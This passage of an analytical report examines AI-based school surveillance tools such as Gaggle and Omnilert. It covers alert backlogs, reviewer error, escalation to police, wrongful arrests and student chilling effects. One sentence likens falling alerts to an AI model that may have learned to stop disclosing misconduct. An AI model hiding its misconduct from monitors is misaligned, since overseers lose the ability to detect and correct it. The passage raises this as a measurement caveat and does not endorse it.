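Suppose one counselor in the hypothetical district handles every alert and has 80 hours a month to do it, enough for about 107 alerts. If 116 arrive each month, her backlog grows by nine a month and reaches about 80 by the end of a nine-month school year. If 518 arrive, it grows by 411 in the first month, and an alert that arrived at the end of that month would wait almost four months if she took them in order.

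Alerts can wait a long time even when she has enough hours, because they arrive unevenly. The simplest queueing model assumes one person, random arrivals and handling times that vary widely:

average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the counselor's available time spent on alerts. When u is 50%, the average wait is 45 minutes. At 90%, it is 6 hours and 45 minutes of working time, or nearly two days for someone who spends four hours a day on alerts. A district therefore needs spare capacity, especially since alerts can arrive in batches. If each alert took 45 minutes, the last of Neosho's 26 alerts would wait almost 19 working hours, unless someone noticed that they all came from one assignment.

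Average waiting times can also hide long delays for urgent alerts. Suppose 112 alerts in a month each wait one hour, but another four, all urgent, arrive at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody opens them until 8 a.m. on Monday. The average wait is about three hours, although four students in danger waited 62 hours. A district should report both the average wait and the longest wait for an urgent alert.

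### How reviewers make mistakes

In 2024–25, only about one in 324 of the items that people reviewed for Gaggle led to an emergency call. People miss more targets when targets are rare, as Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) showed for breast cancer screening in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers.

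Reading a chat differs from reading a mammogram, so the effect may not be the same size. If it were, vendor reviewers would send the school about 11 of the 16 real cases that the software flags in the hypothetical district, compared with 14 if they missed only 12%. Human review would then cut the sensitivity of the whole process from 80% to 56%, and the school would never see the cases the reviewers missed.

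Reviewers also defer to software. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the supplied rating was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. A counselor who sees the label "Active Planning" may likewise read danger into an ambiguous sentence, and a contractor with little training is probably more likely to do so.

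School staff in Lawrence questioned a student who had written "I wanted to kill" about a fly in an email to her grandmother, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025). If Gaggle followed its stated procedure, two people had approved the alert. They may have deferred to the software, rushed or seen too little of the email.

The third problem is alarm fatigue, in which people who receive many false alarms stop responding to real ones. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. About 90% of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be real, so those who received mostly false alarms ignored most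 alarms.

If the alerts had 14% precision, a counselor who behaved this way would follow up on about one in seven. If she chose them at random, she would reach only two of the 16 students at risk. Real counselors should do much better because they can read an alert before deciding, and they know what is at stake. But if false alarms make them skim, they will miss more of the cases that take careful reading to recognize.

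### Checking the reviewers

A vendor can measure how often its reviewers miss cases by planting test items, as Evans and colleagues did. It would write realistic messages from fictional students, mix them into the reviewers' queue and remove them before they reached a school. If one item in every 300 were planted, a contractor working at Gaggle's old pace would see about one an hour. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted items, their true detection rate would probably be between 78% and 97%. The extra targets might also keep reviewers more alert. Airport security managers use a similar method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

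A district can run a drill by telling staff that a test call will come sometime during a given month and recording how long someone takes to answer at night. Planting a fictional suicidal student in a school's alerts would waste counselors' time and could cause panic.

Double review means that two people judge the same items without seeing each other's answers. Gaggle's second review covers only items the first reviewer forwarded, so it isn't double review. The company also told the senators that supervisors regularly review alerts, but checking alerts can't reveal cases that reviewers dismissed. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a better arrangement for a school chatbot. When the chatbot detects a possible risk and the student denies it, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours to check whether it was a false alarm.

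Two independent reviewers also make it possible to estimate how many cases both missed:

estimated total = (cases A found × cases B found) ÷ cases both found

If A finds 40 real cases in a batch, B finds 35, and 28 of these are the same, the estimated total is 50. Together they found 47, so they probably missed about three. The true number is likely to be higher, because both will tend to miss messages in coded language.

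Records of overturned alerts show where a later reviewer disagreed with an earlier one. Officials in Lawrence dismissed almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts, even though Gaggle says its reviewers check everything first. Those reviewers could learn from the officials' decisions, but Gaggle told the senators that schools share no information about specific students with it. GoGuardian does let schools rate the accuracy of its alerts. Feedback to reviewers would also affect Gaggle's software, because the company trains its models on their decisions. If reviewers keep dismissing a certain kind of warning, the next model will learn not to flag it.

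A low rate of overturned alerts isn't necessarily good, since a counselor who agrees with every alert may be deferring to the software. A colleague can test this by judging some of the same cases with the risk category hidden. If counselors are fatigued, quick dismissals should rise during busy weeks even if the mix of alerts stays the same.

### Ways to reduce the load

The table compares four remedies in the hypothetical district, assuming each alert takes 45 minutes of staff time. The error rates for the stricter threshold and the AI reviewer are also assumptions. The row for limited hours assumes that a third of real cases and a third of false alarms occur outside those hours, because a third of Gaggle's alerts do.

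| Change | Alerts a month | Staff hours | At-risk students brought to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 116 | 87 | 16 |
| Stricter threshold (60% sensitivity, 0.3% false positive rate) | 42 | 31 | 12 |
| Sorting by urgency | 116 | 87 | 16, most urgent first |
| AI reviewer that dismisses 80% of false alarms and 10% of real cases | 34 | 26 | 14 |
| Monitoring only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. | 77 | 58 | 11 |

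Sorting alerts by urgency should come first because it shortens the most dangerous waits without discarding any alerts. Only about 6% of Gaggle's alerts in 2020–21 led to emergency phone calls, so a counselor who took those first could usually start on one as soon as she finished her current case. But sorting doesn't reduce the total work. If the counselor is already overloaded, she may never reach the less urgent alerts, which Clements thinks do even more good because they let staff help students before a crisis.

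An AI reviewer saves the most time in this example, and it doesn't get tired. Fewer strangers would also read students' private writing. Former Gaggle contractors told Keierleber that they saw nude photos and sometimes students' names, although the company said they saw only "small snippets of text". But an AI reviewer may dismiss the same real cases that a tired contractor would, at a much greater scale. The small model that Bloom and colleagues tested missed about a third of genuine cases. A vendor could start by having a newer model rank the alerts without dismissing any, while people read a random sample of the lowest-ranked ones.

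A stricter threshold is easier to introduce, but here it misses four at-risk students. It makes sense when staff can't keep up, because an alert left unread for four months doesn't protect anyone. GoGuardian also lets schools adjust how often they receive notifications, which may reduce interruptions but doesn't reduce how much staff have to read.

A district can reduce monitoring by covering fewer hours or fewer topics. Covering fewer hours would miss students who search at night for ways to die. Limiting the topics does less damage. Suicide, self-harm and violence toward others made up 65% of Gaggle's alerts in 2020–21, so a district that turned off everything else could cut its alerts by about a third and still receive all the alerts on those topics. It would lose alerts about drugs, harassment and sexual content, some of which reveal serious abuse.

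Some districts don't have the staff to respond to even a shorter list of alerts. The National Board for Certified Counselors (NBCC, 2025) warns that many schools lack the clinical staff and systems to act on alerts properly. Student Privacy Compass advises schools to have mental health staff and a response plan before they start monitoring. A district without those staff should hire them before it buys monitoring software. Vancouver's three-year contract with Gaggle cost $328,036, about as much as one extra counselor.

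## Deciding who is told: counselors, parents or police

Once staff have reviewed an alert and decided that it needs a response, they escalate it, which means passing it to someone who can act on it. Their choice of person largely determines how much a mistake will hurt the student. A counselor who wrongly suspects her of planning suicide will have an awkward conversation with her, while armed police who wrongly suspect her of carrying a gun may handcuff her on the ground.

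### From an on-screen message to a police visit

| Response | What speaks for it | If the alert is wrong | Can the school undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message to the student, such as a crisis line number | It is instant and private and costs almost nothing | The student ignores it | There is nothing to undo |
| Talk with a counselor | The counselor can ask what the student meant | An awkward conversation and a missed lesson | Mostly, with an apology |
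| Call to a parent | Parents know the child, can lock up medicine or guns, and can stay with her overnight | A frightened family, or a secret revealed | No, because parents can't unlearn what they hear |
| Welfare check, a visit to see whether the student is safe | It reaches a student whose family doesn't answer the phone | A knock at the door, perhaps at night | Partly, since the visitors can leave |
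| Police | They work at all hours and can disarm someone | A search, an arrest or an involuntary psychiatric examination, with some risk of injury | Often not |

A milder response can do more harm than a more forceful one. For a student whose parents would throw her out for being gay, a call home could do more damage than a visit from a calm officer. A school that suspects abuse at home shouldn't contact the parents first either. The effect of a welfare check depends much on who goes. In Neosho, Tracy Clements drove to the student's house herself, but in a district that always sends officers, every check is a police visit.

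Even a conversation at school can lead to punishment. In 2023, 38% of teachers at monitored schools told Laird and colleagues that students had got in trouble for how they reacted when an adult confronted them about something the software found. Among special education teachers, 44% knew of such a case, compared with 32% of other teachers. A student who searched for something harmless can therefore be punished for losing his temper.

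Schools can largely decide in advance who will be told. WHYY's *School districts across Pa. are monitoring students online* reports that a GoGuardian manager told a Pennsylvania school board that the response depends on the content's severity and that the company works with each district to plan it. Depending on the case, GoGuardian's Beacon software can notify school staff, the company's crisis team, parents or police.

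### How often schools use each response

More teachers report that monitoring leads to discipline than to counseling. In CDT's 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring software said it had flagged students for disciplinary action, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counselor or another qualified adult. Forty-four percent knew of a student whom police had contacted. Seventy percent said their school used the software to find violations of disciplinary policy, and 47% said their school used it to identify students in a mental health crisis.

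These are shares of teachers, not of students or alerts, so many teachers can answer yes because of the same well-known case, as with the outing figures. Counseling referrals are usually confidential, so teachers probably know about fewer of them. CDT's definition of monitoring also includes software that shows a teacher what is on students' screens, so some of the discipline was probably for playing games in class. The police question, at least as CDT worded it in 2023, counted school resource officers, the police officers stationed in schools, so a yes could refer to a brief talk in the corridor or to an arrest.

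In 2023 the share of teachers who knew of police contact fell to 38%. In a differently worded question that year, 67% of teachers said they knew a student who had got in trouble because of monitoring. By 2025, according to Laird and colleagues, discipline and police contact were still common but had "largely stabilized or slightly decreased" since the 2023–24 school year. Special education teachers report more police contact than their colleagues do (50% versus 37% in 2022, according to CDT).

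Outside school hours, the choice of response may depend on who is available. Elizabeth Laird told The Markup that CDT began asking about this after a Baltimore school system set its after-hours alerts to go to police automatically. In 2023, 38% of teachers said their school monitored students outside school hours. Of those, 39%, or about 15% of all teachers, said police or another public safety body followed up on the alerts. According to LAist, a ninth grader's mother told CDT that the police heard about her son's alert before she did.

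In 2023, 90% of teachers at monitored schools said their school had a process for responding to alerts, but only 59% knew what it was.

### Involuntary examinations in Polk County

Florida's Baker Act lets the authorities require a mental health evaluation against a person's will if the person poses a risk to themselves or others. In Polk County, whose school district has over 100,000 students, Gaggle sent the district's safety program nearly 500 alerts in four years. These led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, as Lurye reported from officers' statements at school board meetings.

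The one-in-seven ratio measures how often adults responded to an alert by having a student examined. To calculate the software's precision, the district would have to know what the examining clinicians concluded. The other 430 or so alerts weren't necessarily false alarms, since some of those students may have needed a counselor and seen one. The ratio also doesn't show whether the 72 students were better off afterwards.

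The count of nearly 500 alerts in four years also looks too low to include every Gaggle alert. It works out to at most about one a year for every 800 students, whereas in Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle sent alerts about roughly one student in 10 in a single year. Polk's safety program probably received only the most serious alerts, so the share of all Gaggle alerts that end in an involuntary examination would be much lower. Still, once an alert reached this program, an involuntary examination was a fairly common result.

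Sam Boyd, an attorney with the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember these examinations as traumatic and damaging. He is an advocate and gave no numbers, but if he is right, a forceful response also harms some students whom the software correctly flagged, and a school should weigh that harm against the benefit of finding them.

### An arrest in Tennessee

In August 2023 a 13-year-old eighth grader at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was chatting with friends through her school email account, which Gaggle monitored. The friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Officers arrested her before the morning was over. According to her parents' lawsuit, the officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents couldn't speak to her until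 the next day. Her mother says the girl spent the night in a cell. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation.

Tennessee had passed a law that year requiring schools to immediately report any threat of mass violence against a school to law enforcement. Under such a law, staff can still decide whether a message is a threat of that kind, but if they decide it is, they must report it. An official who dismisses a real threat faces far worse consequences than one who reports a joke, so many will report when in doubt.

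Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school system had not used the product as intended, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. He wished the school had treated the joke as "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment". Gaggle didn't arrest anyone, but it sells alerts about threats to schools in states that require them to report threats. O'Daffer and colleagues also found that it advertises contacting law enforcement itself "as needed" after hours. Gaggle can therefore foresee that an alert may lead to police involvement. Before sending these schools an alert about violence, it could require its reviewers to read the whole conversation and include relevant context, such as the teasing that came before the joke.

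Some reports go directly to law enforcement instead of the school. A Florida lawyer told Lurye about a teenage client who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours. When a company goes straight to the police, teachers who know the student have little chance to explain that she was joking.

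### A canceled alert in Baltimore County

Baltimore County, Maryland, uses Omnilert to scan school camera images for guns. Because Omnilert analyzes images instead of text, its error rates can't be used to judge products like Gaggle. But people handle its alerts in much the same way as Gaggle's, by reviewing them and then canceling them or passing them on.

On October 20, 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old holding a bag of chips outside Kenwood High School. The timing comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

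| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a facilitator with the police department review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

Eight officers came, several with guns drawn. They ordered Allen and three friends to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to the summary of the students' complaint in *School’s AI Surveillance System Flagged Student’s Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). One officer thanked the boys for not running away, which he said "would have been a real problem."

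Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Banner gives the fullest account of the findings. The principal had received the alert as a text message, opened the link and zoomed in on the image. The cancellation arrived as a separate text, which the principal noticed only after the police had cleared the school grounds. Five people from the school system and ten from the police department had received the alert. The district said it had trained administrators on the system, but it had no attendance logs, so investigators couldn't confirm this. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that investigators also noted that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

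The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train school executives and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained its administrators in November 2025.

The report also concluded that the software "did not show any bias" because it analyzes objects, in this case the position and angle of Allen's hand, and not race or gender. That is a weak test, because software can make more mistakes about one group without using race as an input. Investigators would need to compare false alarms by race to find out whether this software does. Allen is Black, and his grandfather has asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white, which investigators can't answer by examining the software.

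Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said its system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology (2025). Both statements can be true. The district had received thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required notifying the police. Such a system is safe only if people discard the rest. The reviewers at Kenwood discarded this one within two minutes, but the principal then acted on the original alert, so the police responded based on the software's detection alone.

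On November 17, 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its board of education and individual school and police officials. They claim that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. The complaint accuses the officials of deploying the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The students want damages and a court order barring such systems in the county until the county has procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

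According to the complaint, the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot of the original alert, and the officer forwarded it to the police. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels the alert, but a link to the alert's current status would have shown "canceled" to everyone who opened it. The Lawyers' Committee also recommends that the dispatch system record cancellations automatically, that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and that officers know when a call began with an AI alert.

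Sending each alert to fewer people would help too. Suppose staff cancel 3,000 alerts, and each person who received one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on it anyway. The district should expect four or five mistaken responses if each alert went to 15 people, but only one or two if it went to five.

Text monitoring can fail in the same way. GoGuardian sends its first email to staff before the company's reviewer has checked the warning, so someone who has read only that email may act on a warning the reviewer has already rejected.

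### How certain a school should be before it calls the police

The break-even formula in the section on thresholds compares sending an alert with doing nothing. A school that could send a counselor needs to ask what the police would add, so it should count only the extra harm they cause and the extra harm they prevent:

break-even precision = extra harm caused ÷ (extra harm caused + extra harm prevented)

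The more harm a response does to a safe student, the higher the precision it needs. Let one unit be the harm a counselor does by questioning a safe student. As before, a student in danger suffers 50 units of harm if missed, and a counselor can prevent a quarter of that. Suppose a police visit does 20 units of harm to a safe student and prevents 40% of the harm to one in danger.

| | Counselor | Police |
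|---|---|---|
| Harm to a student who is safe | 1 | 20 |
| Harm prevented for a student in danger | 12.5 | 20 |
| Break-even precision, compared with doing nothing | 7% | 50% |
| Break-even precision for police instead of a counselor | – | 72% |

The last figure is 19 ÷ (19 + 7.5). If an alert has a 60% chance of being real, calling the police is better than doing nothing, but sending a counselor is better still.

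The calculation should count only the harm that remains after the school corrects its mistake. If an apology and a cleared record could repair half of the harm from a mistaken police visit, that harm would drop from 20 units to 10, and the break-even would drop from 72% to 55%. The harm from a strip search can't be repaired that way. If police visits also do five units of harm to students who are in danger, as Boyd's remark suggests they might, the break-even rises from 72% to 88%.

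A mild response can also identify which students need a more forceful one. In the hypothetical district, the software flags 116 students a month, of whom 16 are in danger. Suppose a counselor talks to all 116, correctly clears 95 of the 100 who are safe, and remains worried about 14 or so of the 16 who are in danger. Of the roughly 19 students she is still worried about, 74% are in danger, which is just enough to justify calling the police.

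| Response to the 116 alerts | Harm prevented | Harm caused | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police for everyone | 320 | 2,000 | −1,680 |
| Counselor for everyone | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Counselor for everyone, then police for the 19 she is worried about | 308 | 195 | 113 |

The numbers are invented. A district that put the harm of a police visit at five units would call the police far more readily, but it would have to defend that figure to the families of students like Allen.

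### When delay can kill

All of this assumes that a counselor can reach the student in time. School officials in Lawrence, Kansas, say Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, it flagged threatening messages that some people believe would have led to a school shooting. In such cases, a school that waits until it is certain may act too late.

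The formula can account for urgency. Suppose a student writes that she has just swallowed pills. Emergency responders who leave at once might prevent 80% of the harm, or 40 units, while a counselor who arrives an hour later might prevent only 2.5. If the emergency response does as much harm to a safe student as the police visit did, the break-even precision falls from 72% to 34%. In the case of a possible gunman, if stopping an attack prevents 2,000 units of harm, sending the police is worthwhile at a precision of only 1%.

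The break-even also falls when no counselor is on call. At 2 a.m., the alternative to sending police may be doing nothing until morning, which lowers the break-even from 72% to 50%. Alerts are no more reliable at that hour, so the district is accepting more mistaken police visits. It could avoid many of them by paying a counselor to be on call.

Even in an emergency, a quick check is usually worth the time. Suppose 80 of 100 alerts about pills are real, and a two-minute check catches 90% of the false alarms. The check spares 18 safe students 20 units of harm each, or 360 in total. Responders could prevent 3,200 units of harm to the other 80 students, so the check is worthwhile unless the delay reduces that benefit by more than about 11%. If only 34 of the 100 alerts were real, the check would be worthwhile unless the delay reduced the benefit by more than about 87%. The check is worth somewhat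 less if the person doing it sometimes dismisses a real case.

When even a two-minute delay is too long, responders can set out while staff keep checking, and turn back if the alert is false. This works only if a cancellation reaches them on the way. At Kenwood, staff canceled the alert 11 minutes before the principal reported it and 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. A dispatcher who had checked the alert's status could therefore have stopped the response without delaying help to anyone.

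Responding faster to alerts doesn't help when the software misses a threat. In January 2025, an Omnilert system failed to detect the gun used in a shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, according to ArcaMax. Schools also need a way for students and staff to call for help without waiting for an alert.

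## Finding out whether people stop writing and seeking help

Monitoring software can only find a student who writes something revealing where the software can read it. Students who know about the software may stop doing that. This is called the chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech, searches or requests for help because they think someone is watching.

The harm depends on how a student holds back. She may say less, for instance by leaving her feelings out of an English essay. She may switch to another channel, such as a friend's phone, where she can still talk and search but the school can't see it. If the school laptop is her only computer, she may not look up health information at all. She may also decide against emailing a counselor. Switching channels mainly makes her harder for the school to find. Giving up on the search or the email deprives her of help directly,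 even if the software would never have flagged her.

### What students report

In 2022 CDT surveyed students about schools monitoring students' online activity. Of the 348 whose schools did so, 48% agreed that they do not share their true thoughts or ideas because they know the school may be monitoring what they do online, down from 58% in 2021. In the same group, 78% agreed that they are more careful with online searches for the same reason, compared with 80% the year before.

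These answers don't measure how much students stopped writing, or what kind of writing they stopped. A student who stopped swearing in group chats and one who stopped writing about wanting to die would both agree with the first statement. More careful searching is partly what schools want. The wording also names monitoring as the cause, but some teenagers would hide their thoughts from a school even if it had no monitoring software.

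More boys than girls reported holding back (56% versus 42%), which matters because most young people who die by suicide are boys. Students with learning differences also reported it more often than those without (60% versus 45%). The share was 67% among students with physical disabilities, but only 48 of them answered, so the true figure could be between about 53% and 79%.

CDT also surveyed 1,008 teachers, and two-thirds agreed that students who know about monitoring are less likely to visit sites that might help them, such as pages on mental health support or on coming out to their families. Teachers rarely see students' searches for help, so their answers are informed guesses.

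Students can approve of monitoring and still hold back. In the same survey, 66% of students were comfortable with their school using monitoring to find out whether a student was in a mental health crisis. A district that finds majority support in a student poll can't assume that students will keep writing as before.

Young people view social media monitoring less favorably than parents and school staff do. Burke, Triplett and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity*, surveyed 206 people aged 18 to 22, 205 parents, 77 teachers and 41 school administrators in October 2019. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support was 3.84 among the young adults and between 4.76 and 4.92 in the other groups. One young adult wrote, "I would simply not use social media at all" under monitoring, and another expected students to open new accounts with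 false details.

Those are predictions from a convenience sample recruited online, and the survey left out younger teenagers. It also asked about public posts, which students can make private more easily than they can school email. But research on security cameras gives some support to the prediction that people will move elsewhere. Burke and colleagues cite a review of interview studies in which students thought cameras often pushed risky behavior into hallways and restrooms with less coverage.

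### What people do when they learn of surveillance

The best-known study of actual behavior is about Wikipedia readers. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. He took the subjects from a list of keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media, which kept him from picking articles that suited his theory. Views rose until June 2013, then dropped abruptly and kept falling. He did not find this pattern in his comparison groups of less sensitive articles.

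Part of the fall may have other explanations. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had raised interest in terrorism, and some of that interest would have faded anyway. The page counts left out mobile readers, whose numbers were growing. Penney also couldn't follow individuals, so he couldn't tell people who stopped reading about terrorism from people who read about it somewhere else.

Any effect could be much larger or smaller in schools. A Wikipedia reader had almost no chance of hearing from the National Security Agency, whereas a student may be called out of class within the hour. That could make her more cautious, or it could make her write more if she wants a counselor to notice, as some students in Neosho reportedly do.

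Nobody appears to have run a comparable study in schools. Researchers haven't published counts of students' health searches or requests to see a counselor before and after a school began monitoring, or compared those counts with counts from similar schools that don't monitor. They also haven't measured how many students in danger switch to their own phones.

### How silence changes the alert figures

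In the hypothetical district, the software flags 16 of the 20 students at serious risk each month, along with about 100 harmless ones. Suppose 40% of the at-risk students, or eight, move to channels the school doesn't monitor. The software still flags 80% of the other 12, or 9.6 on average, so its effective sensitivity across all 20 falls from 80% to 48%. Harmless students write as before, so false alarms stay at about 100 and precision falls from 14% to 9%.

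The 40% is an assumption and doesn't come from CDT's survey. The table compares this case with two others. In one, students write as before, but eight of them are no longer at risk. In the other, 40% of all students, at risk or not, do their revealing writing elsewhere.

| | Before | At-risk students go quiet | Risk really falls | Everyone goes quiet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students at risk | 20 | 20 | 12 | 20 |
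| Real cases flagged | 16 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Real cases missed | 4 | 10.4 | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 | about 60 |
| Total alerts | about 116 | about 110 | about 110 | about 70 |
| Precision | 14% | 9% | 9% | 14% |

A district sees only its alerts and what staff conclude about them, so it can't distinguish eight students who recovered from eight who went quiet. In both cases the number of confirmed cases falls by 40%, and the district could announce in good faith that fewer students were in crisis. Students going quiet is also another possible explanation for why staff in Neosho rated far fewer students high risk after Beacon arrived. However, staff there carried out about as many risk assessments as before, which counts somewhat against that explanation.

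The last column would look even better to administrators, because alerts fall by 40%, precision holds steady, and the work drops from 87 hours a month to 52, at 45 minutes an alert. But the software misses more than half of the students at risk. A drop in flags on an AI model is just as ambiguous when the model may have learned to stop disclosing misconduct.

In the example, monitoring still brings nearly ten students in danger to a counselor's attention, but a district has to subtract those who would have come forward without it. If five of the 20 would have asked an adult for help and monitoring deterred two of them, the software would have to find two students who wouldn't have asked even without monitoring, just to make up for the two it deterred.

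### The Lawrence lawsuit

In Lawrence, Kansas, where officials judged almost two-thirds of Gaggle's alerts nonissues, a dispute over whether monitoring silences students has reached federal court. After the district turned on Gaggle in November 2023, student journalists at Lawrence High School's newspaper objected that it exposed their notes and drafts to the administrators they sometimes criticized. They cited Kansas laws protecting student publications and reporters' confidential sources, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence journalism students convince district to reverse course on AI surveillance* (2024). The district had told them it didn't monitor files on teachers' accounts, but they discovered that Gaggle could scan a teacher's file if a student account edited it.

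The district replied that Gaggle had alerted it to 31 imminent threats to students' well-being. The students said one official accused them of valuing press rights above their classmates' mental health. In April 2024, five months after the talks began, the district agreed to exempt journalism students from the scanning.

The district and the students now suing it disagree about whether it stopped monitoring student journalists' devices. In July 2024 the superintendent told the school board that it had, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board's spyware renewal leaves student journalists' concerns unresolved*. Schneider (2026) reports in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* that the students allege the district never honored the exemption. If they are right, student reporters were promising sources confidentiality they couldn't provide.

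Nine current and former students filed the suit in August 2025, alleging violations of the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which bars unreasonable searches. They object to searches of every student's work without suspicion of wrongdoing, and to the removal of art and photographs from students' accounts. They also allege that Gaggle "frequently intercepts and seizes" messages asking for help before they reach teachers, counselors or parents, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* (2025).

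One piece of evidence for that claim is a test in which Natasha Torkzaban, one of the plaintiffs, emailed the newspaper's faculty adviser and falsely said she was worried about her mental health. The lawsuit alleges that the adviser never received the email, according to Kautsch's opinion column *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*. The student journalists also found that Gaggle failed to detect some test messages about self-harm, as Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. A handful of tests can't establish how often emails go missing or messages about self-harm go undetected. The district could estimate how often emails like Torkzaban's go missing by sending 50 from test accounts and counting how many arrive. Even if the software raises an alert about each email it blocks, the message may reach an administrator instead of the adult the student chose to trust.

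The district denies breaking the law. In court filings described in the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*, it argues that students had no reasonable expectation of privacy on school-owned platforms and that the software only flagged and "temporarily quarantined" material. It also says students were free to use Microsoft 365, which the district provided without monitoring. That may be a good answer to a claim about restricted speech, but it weakens the safety case for the software, because a student planning suicide can use Microsoft 365 too.

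In the fall of 2025 the district replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product, without a public announcement or a board vote. According to Smith, it then asked the court to dismiss the case, in part because it had stopped using Gaggle, and did not mention the replacement in its filings. The superintendent later told Smith's news outlet that the change would save about $35,000 that year. In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil rejected the district's argument that it had stopped using Gaggle as a reason to dismiss the case. Apart from changing vendors, she wrote, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior" (The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*). She removed the school board and two administrators as defendants but let the constitutional claims against the district continue.

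Student journalists had asked on October 30, 2025 for records of the switch. Kansas law gives an agency three business days to provide records, explain a delay or refuse. The Budget (2026), the Lawrence High School newspaper, reports that the district took three months to quote a fee of $12,815 and then missed the judge's April 13 deadline. The district released its first documents the following evening.

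In June 2026 Vratil ruled that the district had not acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students* (2026). She noted evidence that officials were concerned with managing public perception of the monitoring. In July she ordered the district to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees and costs.

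Those rulings settle only the records dispute. No court has yet decided whether the monitoring itself is constitutional. When Schneider reported on the case on September 30, 2026, it was still heading for a jury trial in January 2027. Other districts wouldn't learn from a verdict how many students have stopped writing or seeking help, because the plaintiffs don't need to prove a rate to win.

### Exposed documents in Vancouver, Washington

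Students may also hold back because they don't trust the school to keep what it collects private. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle saved a screenshot of whatever set off each alert. Reporters from The Seattle Times and The Associated Press asked the district what kinds of content Gaggle flagged, and officials sent them links to the screenshots without realizing the links needed no password. The reporters could read almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, some about suicide attempts, according to Newsday.

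Gaggle has since changed the system so that after 72 hours only people with a Gaggle login can open a screenshot. The company says the links must stay open until then because school staff often get alerts on their phones late at night and need to respond quickly. Staff do need quick access, but anyone who obtains a link in those three days can still read the document. Requiring a code sent to the staff member's phone would add a few seconds and keep everyone else out.

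A student who holds back isn't necessarily being irrational. One student in Vancouver wrote about a suicide attempt, and her words were copied to another company's server, where strangers could read them. The published accounts don't include data on whether Vancouver students wrote less after the news came out, which would have been a natural test much like Penney's.

During the school district's trial of Gaggle in Durham, North Carolina, a student raised concerns about losing trust in teachers, and an advocate reported that another student had been outed. The school board voted to stop using the software because it didn't think the benefit was worth the risk to students' relationships with adults.

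### Choices that may reduce silence

Districts that keep monitoring can change how they do it. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of the following changes makes students more willing to write or ask for help, although there is some indirect evidence.

Clear notice is the easiest measure to provide, but many districts provide it badly. In CDT's 2022 survey, about four in five parents and students who had used a school device remembered signing a form about it. Fewer than half of those who signed remembered that the form covered how the school would track students online. Some parents told the reporters who investigated Vancouver that their schools had buried the disclosure in long technology forms or left it out.

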